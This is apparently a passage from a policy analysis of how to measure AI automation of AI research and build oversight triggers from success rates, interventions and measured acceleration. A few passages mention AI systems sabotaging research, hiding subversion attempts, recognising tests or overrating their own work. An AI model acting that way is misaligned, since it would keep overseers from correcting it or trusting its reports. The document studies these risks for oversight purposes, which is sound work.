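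Some of the work counted as finished without help may be flawed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports staff complaints that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. If reviewers rejected half of it, as the maintainers in METR's study did with code that had passed its tests, the 46 percent would fall to 23. That is probably too pessimistic, because a classifier can detect when a researcher sends work back.

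Running several agents at once could also make them look worse than they are. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak. A researcher who sets four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer gets what they wanted, but counting each run separately could give one success and three failures.

The rate also doesn't measure how much work agents attempt. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that by October, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objected to an earlier figure of this kind because OpenAI had not shown that more agent hours produce proportionally more science. That is fair, but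 if agents attempt several times as many tasks and still succeed on a third of them, they finish several times as many.

### Which tasks researchers hand over

The November rates vary widely by kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar gives August to October figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure.

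| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

None of these reaches 80 percent. Monitoring comes closest, but even one failure in five may be too many to leave an agent alone overnight. Some of the differences may reflect the length of the tasks as well as their type, if launching a run typically takes a person longer than answering a question.

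Success rates differ so much between kinds of task that the overall rate depends on what researchers choose to delegate. If they gave agents only monitoring and code for running models, the same agents would succeed on 36 percent of tasks when monitoring made up 20 percent of them, and on 57 percent when it made up 60 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise since March.

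Changes in what people delegate could also have hidden some progress, since people tend to delegate harder tasks once agents can do the easy ones. If agents became ten percentage points better at both kinds of work while monitoring fell from 60 to 20 percent of the tasks, the overall rate would drop from 57 to 46 percent. It is unclear which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of the March tasks.

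The calculation leaves out tasks that researchers never delegate to agents. If they delegated 60 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would finish 28 percent of all such tasks without help, not 46. The tasks left out are likely to be the ones that need the most judgement. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas with Codex, and one said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every core idea, Infobae reports.

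### One set of figures, two trends

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, used OpenAI's figures to challenge forecasts that rely on METR's horizons. In September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's real tasks at about 15 minutes and found that it had barely moved between January and July. After the November release, he put it at 16 minutes, a figure he had adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He reads an 80 percent horizon of about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

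As a rough check, the table converts the slopes calculated earlier from OpenAI's headline figures into horizons. It takes the middle of each range as the task length, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.

| | March | October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

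The same data can support both Naam and the forecasters he criticises, because the 50 percent horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's, while the 80 percent horizon barely grew.

The lower row is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those used to fit it. If the October rates had been 48 and 33 percent instead of 46 and 35, the 80 percent horizon would have been 34 minutes, about twice as long, while the 50 percent horizon would have risen only to 2 hours 35 minutes. Naam's reading uses more of OpenAI's data, so it deserves more weight than this check, but it has the same problem of changing tasks.

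A flat stretch at 80 percent also needn't last. METR's 80 percent horizon stalled in late 2025 before it jumped with Claude Mythos Preview. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects something similar in AI research. Models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a famous open problem three years later, and he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which they improved so fast. Whether it does depends largely on how easily research results can be checked, and mathematical results are unusually easy to check.

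### Why METR's horizons are so much longer

Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80 percent horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are projected from a model's score on a general capability index, using a rule of thumb that the 80 percent horizon doubles with every five points. The longest horizon METR had measured by May, Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents in October probably ran on stronger models than Mythos Preview, so the like-for-like gap is likely to be larger, but how much larger depends on the rule of thumb.

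Much of the gap may arise because METR used outside contractors to time its tasks, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time an insider would take. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than such contractors, but he points out that this would explain at most a tenfold gap, and the actual gap is 33-fold.

A stricter standard of success could explain the rest. If the people who receive an agent's work reject one in ten results that would pass an automatic test, the agent needs an 89 percent pass rate for 80 percent of its results to be accepted. That raises the required odds of passing from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, which shortens the horizon on Opus 4.5's curve by a factor of 3.3. Multiplied by the other factor of ten, this gives 33. Nobody has measured either factor at OpenAI, so the match only illustrates how ordinary differences in measurement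 could produce a gap this large.

OpenAI's November count also allows little help, so a run presumably no longer counts as the agent's own if a user interrupts to hurry it along, even if the agent would have finished anyway. METR's test tasks have no users who could interrupt the agent.

Naam's stronger point is that the gap has grown, and these explanations account for its growth less well than its size. A constant tenfold difference in human times would leave both horizons doubling at the same pace. OpenAI's internal capability index rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025, or about 9.6 points from March to October. By the rule of thumb, the 80 percent horizon should have grown almost fourfold, but in the table above it grew 1.3-fold. Either researchers were handing over harder work, or benchmark gains are translating into high reliability more slowly than before, and the published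 figures are consistent with both.

### Anthropic's Automation Index

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research in which AI plays each role on Epoch AI's scale. Its R&D Automation Index draws on internal work records, including Slack messages, and assigns each kind of task an automation level. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that the index weights tasks by human working time and that Claude provides some ratings.

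By this measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It does at least large chunks of more than 90 percent of the work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company as saying that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the research. Anthropic gives the example of Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing and testing it, and asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. OpenAI's classifier might or might not count that question as an intervention.

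The index, like the scale it uses, doesn't include a success rate, so comparing its 26 percent with OpenAI's 35 or 46 percent doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more independent.

Claude's role probably grew more gradually than the rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months suggests. The scale has only whole-number levels, so a task on which Claude's role grows slowly stays at level 3 until a rater decides that it has reached level 4. If many tasks were near that boundary in the spring, a modest improvement would have moved them all to level 4 at once. For the same reason, the figure could stall later even if Claude's role keeps growing within level 4.

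Weighting tasks by current human time would also make the index understate automation most where automation had gone furthest. Suppose a team spends 50 hours on coding and 50 on planning, and Claude then takes the lead on coding and cuts the human time spent on it to 10 hours. With the original weights, Claude leads 50 percent of the work. With weights based on current human time, coding counts for 10 hours out of 60, so Claude leads 17 percent.

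Another difficulty is that Claude did the rating, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate its own part. It might also have more evidence of that part, since an agent logs everything it does, while a decision two people reach over lunch may leave one line on Slack or none. If a newer model rated the later months, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. Anthropic believes any developer could build the same index from its own records and have a third party validate it, which would be the obvious way to test for these problems.

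### When staff rate the help they get

Both companies also surveyed their employees. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told colleagues that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

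OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents get at least as much done as 100 without them, a gain of at least 1.7 times. A team that believed in a twelvefold gain should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 colleagues. The two companies use different models, and colleagues supply ideas and criticism that agents don't, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 is a good reason to distrust such survey answers.

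METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar surveys.

In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement uses nearly the same comparison. A preference among 28 people is weak evidence of an effect on output, though it was nearly unanimous.

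### What outsiders found

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

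Very little of that speedup came from agents working alone. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The blogger thezvi quotes METR on this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company can apparently come close to doubling its pace while people still take part in nearly everything. A measure of how much agents finish unaided would have captured only part of that change.

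Outsiders can only partly check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The study was not a controlled experiment, and the index covers well-specified tasks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

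Published results are easier to check than internal ones. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written. The next day it withdrew three because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can find a sign error by reading the proof, but an equivalent mistake in an internal training experiment might go unnoticed until someone tried to build on it.

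*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), a pair of case studies from July, tested whole projects instead of single tasks. Agents worked on research questions from studies that had not yet been published, so they could not look up the answers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers, who knew the questions best, rejected the results. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show how a task-by-task count could mislead. A classifier applied to those sessions might well have marked the data loading, training runs and debugging as successes, even though the resulting paper was rejected.

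## How could the three measures be combined into a trigger?

An intervention count misses mistakes that nobody notices, run time falls as agents get faster, and a success rate depends on which tasks people delegate to agents. A rule that uses several measures can make up for some of these weaknesses, but it has to specify how to combine the measures and what a company must do when the rule applies.

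### A trigger written out in full

The trigger in this table is invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Kind of task | Research engineering projects that the company's staff finished in the past six months, which the evaluator picks at random |
| Task length | 30 to 50 hours for an experienced employee |
| Success | A researcher who doesn't know whether a person or an agent did the work accepts it without major repairs |
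| Interventions allowed | Two per project, and one hour of human time in total. A run that needs more counts as a failure |
| Success rate | 80 percent |
| Confidence | 95 percent, from 100 projects with one run each |
| Who measures | An outside evaluator, within 30 days of the company first using the model internally |
| What follows | The company stops using the model to design or train its successors until the evaluator accepts its plan for overseeing that work |
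| If the result is unclear | A person approves each training run that the model proposes, until a second test |

With 100 projects, 87 or more successes prove a crossing, and the last row covers scores from 73 to 86.

Staff have already done these projects, so nobody has to spend 4,000 hours timing people on them, but the company's records of how long each one took may be rough. For each project, the evaluator would have to restore the code and data to their state before it began and check that the model had not seen the finished work in training.

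The definition of success includes the intervention limit because an agent could meet separate thresholds for success rate and average interventions while often needing more help than the limit allows. Suppose an agent completes 50 projects alone and 30 with five interventions each, and fails the other 20 with no interventions. Its success rate is 80 percent and it averages 1.5 interventions per project, but it completes only half the projects within the limit of two.

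### Every condition or any of them

A simpler rule could set one threshold for each measure. The next table applies such a rule to an invented agent and to the model that replaces it six months later, both working on 40-hour projects.

| Measure | Bar | Agent | Its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, with help | At least 80% | 62% | 85% |
| Interventions per project | At most 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
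| Typical time between human inputs | At least 8 hours | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Rule that requires every condition | | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Rule that requires any condition | | Triggered | Triggered |

If the trigger requires every condition, it misses the successor, which is better than the first agent in every way that matters but finishes its work in under eight hours. If the trigger requires only one condition, it restricts the first agent, even though that agent fails at more than a third of its projects.

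Measurement error widens the difference between the rules. Suppose each of the three tests detects a real crossing 80 percent of the time and reports a false one 5 percent of the time, with independent errors. Requiring all three tests to agree would detect only 51 percent of real crossings (0.8^3) and almost never raise a false alarm. Requiring only one would detect 99 percent of real crossings but raise a false alarm in 14 percent of tests on weaker agents. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because all three figures would come from the same runs, and the difference between the rules would be smaller.

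It makes sense for a trigger to require all of its conditions when together they describe a single ability, such as succeeding within a set limit on human help. Requiring any one of them suits conditions that describe separate routes to the same danger, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest thresholds for AI research. Run time fits neither case. It is more useful in a rule about oversight, such as one requiring independent monitoring of any agent that works for eight hours without a person seeing what it does.

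### How much warning a lower level gives

An early-warning level is a lower threshold at which a company should start preparing for the real one. One way to set it is to keep the task length and lower the required success rate from 80 to 50 percent. In May 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If both double every four months, the 50 percent horizon reaches 40 hours by about October 2026 and the 80 percent horizon reaches it around August 2027. The delay formula gives nine and a half months of warning. The warning would be less than five months if horizons double every two months, and about 17 months if they double every seven.

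The other option is to keep the 80 percent bar and use shorter tasks. To get a warning of M months when horizons double every D months, the rule-maker divides the task length by 2^(M/D). With a doubling time of four months, a year's warning before 40-hour tasks requires setting the trigger at 5-hour tasks. Unlike the first option, this one doesn't depend on the slope. With a doubling time of two months, though, the trigger falls to tasks of about 38 minutes, a level Mythos Preview had already passed, so anyone who expects growth that fast should treat the warning as already given.

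Slow reporting can use up much of the margin. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July. The previous report dated from February. If a model crossed a warning level on 16 July and Anthropic kept to the same schedule, it would disclose the crossing about seven months later, leaving two and a half months of the nine-and-a-half-month margin.

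Announcements of new models would often reveal a crossing sooner, but only for models that a company releases. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work but had no plans to release it. A warning level should therefore apply from a model's first internal use.

### What happens to a measure once a rule depends on it

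Companies have reasons to distort these measures in both directions. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, while Toner and colleagues point out that companies may share figures selectively to attract investors. A trigger with serious consequences strengthens the motive to understate automation.

The easiest way for a company to make its AI look less autonomous is to add approvals for show. If the company requires a click every hour, a 20-hour run gains 20 interventions that together take less than two minutes of human time. An outside evaluator can switch the clicks off and see whether the result changes, but a rule based on everyday use doesn't include that test. Chan and colleagues note that approval may be perfunctory and propose testing how often a company's oversight catches an AI system instructed to sabotage the research.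 If staff approve most of the planted sabotage, their clicks should not count as supervision.

Run times are just as easy to manipulate. A company could avoid a limit of 24 unsupervised hours by having someone check in at hour 23, and a company that wants a record could tell its agent to keep rechecking finished work. Counting all runs on a project as one, unless a person changed something between them, would remove the benefit of splitting up a run. It would not prevent companies from padding run times with unnecessary work, which is a good reason to use task length instead.

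The choice of tasks can change a success rate substantially, even when the results are reported honestly. Anthropic's CoBench test, introduced in August, measures how often a model finds the cause of a problem that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. This is sensible because easy problems would not separate strong models, but it lowers the scores. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. If the filter had removed 40 problems out of 100, and Model 2 could solve all 40, it would have scored about 78 percent on the full set. An evaluator can avoid this effect by drawing tasks at random from all recent work.

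A company can also fail to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 90 percent, but a tight token limit cuts off one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. Its average score falls to 81 percent, and its chance of reaching the 87 successes needed to prove a crossing falls from 88 percent to about 8 percent. A poor scaffold would have the same effect, even if the company did not intend it.

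A strict grader would also lower the agent's score. If the developer's own model grades the results and wrongly rejects one good result in ten, the agent that is 90 percent reliable again scores 81 percent. Outside reviewers could re-grade a random sample of results without seeing the model's grades. If they agreed with the model on all 59 results in a sample, they could be 95 percent confident that it was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. An error rate just under 5 percent could still lower the agent's score to about 85 percent if every error were a good result wrongly rejected.

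### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research because the model could not fully automate that research. Models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains why the survey could not support that conclusion.

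The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

Five of the 16 initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR, which received only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, it could not have corrected the answers of employees who had underestimated the model.

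The wording may also have lowered the answers. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might reveal acceleration earlier.

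Anthropic does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption, but advised readers to use the original. Anthropic's August report did add evidence that depends less on opinion. thezvi reports that Anthropic treats 85 percent on CoBench as the level at which a model could replace its research staff. The company's assessment therefore includes a success rate, though its policy still does not. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the rating for automated research as still "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

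The review also shows that an outside evaluator's independence can depend heavily on the company. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it requested no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to let the company redact only sensitive details. For the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review but had not used it. The invented trigger would need to guarantee the evaluator's right to publish.

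### Is autonomy the right thing to limit?

This question arises because, as METR pointed out, research could speed up greatly before it is fully automated. METR gave the example of a company in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people still choose the direction.

Suppose people spend 100 days on a project, 90 carrying out the research and 10 directing it. If AI does the 90 days' work 20 times faster, the project takes 14.5 days (10 + 90/20), and research moves almost seven times as fast. The gain would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power. People still direct every project, so a trigger that requires agents to work without human direction would never apply.

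If AI then takes over the directing at the same speed, the project takes five days. The automated share of the original work rises only from 90 to 100 percent, but the pace nearly triples. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

High autonomy does not guarantee acceleration either. If agents could do whole projects alone but cost so much that a company with 1,000 researchers could afford only enough of them to do the work of 20 more, they would add 2 percent to its research workforce.

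Autonomy still matters for control. The company in METR's example would produce results almost seven times as fast, leaving its staff about a seventh of the time to check each one. A measure of speed would show how much pressure reviewers were under, but not whether they were still catching errors. A rule-maker worried about losing control of the research therefore needs to measure human involvement and its quality, while one worried about having too little time to respond should measure the pace of progress.

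### Metrics that researchers have proposed

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, and rate how feasible each would be to collect.

| Metric | Feasibility | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tests | High | Test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Participants' skills vary between trials |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Test settings are less realistic |
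| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Models may recognise a test |
| Computing power needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | AI may not have caused the gain |
| Staff views on productivity | High | People judge their own speed-up badly |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Time spent is not output |
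| Defects found in AI's work | Low to moderate | Some defects surface late or never |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | AI may hide them |
| Researcher numbers and performance | Moderate to high | Hiring changes for other reasons |
| How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | Market demand also affects it |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Larger training runs also raise it |
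| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the list |

They want evaluators to report time horizons for the research tests at several success rates, such as 50 and 80 percent. None of the 14 metrics is an intervention count, although the records of researchers' time would include the hours they spend directing agents and reviewing the agents' work.

They advise reading the metrics together. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone. A trigger could be based on that combination, and a company could not avoid setting it off by adding approvals, because the defects would remain.

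Toner and colleagues sort their indicators into broad abilities, tests specific to AI research, and signs from inside companies. They suggest tracking how often people review or intervene in different tasks, and what fraction of improvements would earn an AI system first authorship. They mark success on tasks that take people a long time, the impressions of AI researchers, and measurements of research progress as especially valuable and easy to collect now. Measurements of progress include how much computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of error.

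### Should a rule wait for measured acceleration?

Measured acceleration is a strong candidate for the main threshold because it counts progress whether agents work alone or with people, and a company cannot lower it by adding approvals or splitting runs. But it must measure progress rather than activity. For example, Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merged each day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025, and rose faster in 2026, but this may only mean that agents write longer programs.

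The main argument against waiting for a measured change of pace is delay. Toner and colleagues expect ability tests to give earlier signals than data from inside companies, because a model must be able to do a task before staff hand it over. Measuring the change also takes time. Even with a year of data, METR could only estimate that Anthropic was moving at between 1.5 and 2.8 times its earlier pace. A company moving at double speed would have made two normal years of progress in that time, and an evaluator still could not have said whether its pace had doubled.

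Anthropic sets its trigger below the level of acute danger. thezvi quotes its August report as calling a doubled pace "a potential early warning", while the acute danger is research that compounds until AI gains a thousandfold to ten-billionfold effective scale-up within a year. If that scale-up uses the same units as Anthropic's example of a ninefold gain in a normal year, it equals about three (9^3 is 729) to ten and a half normal years of progress in one year. A doubling would then be fairly close to the lower end.

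A rule could use success rates on long tasks with limited human help as the early warning and measured pace as the main threshold. Reaching either one would require a company to take some action, so it could not avoid the rule by keeping people involved in every project.
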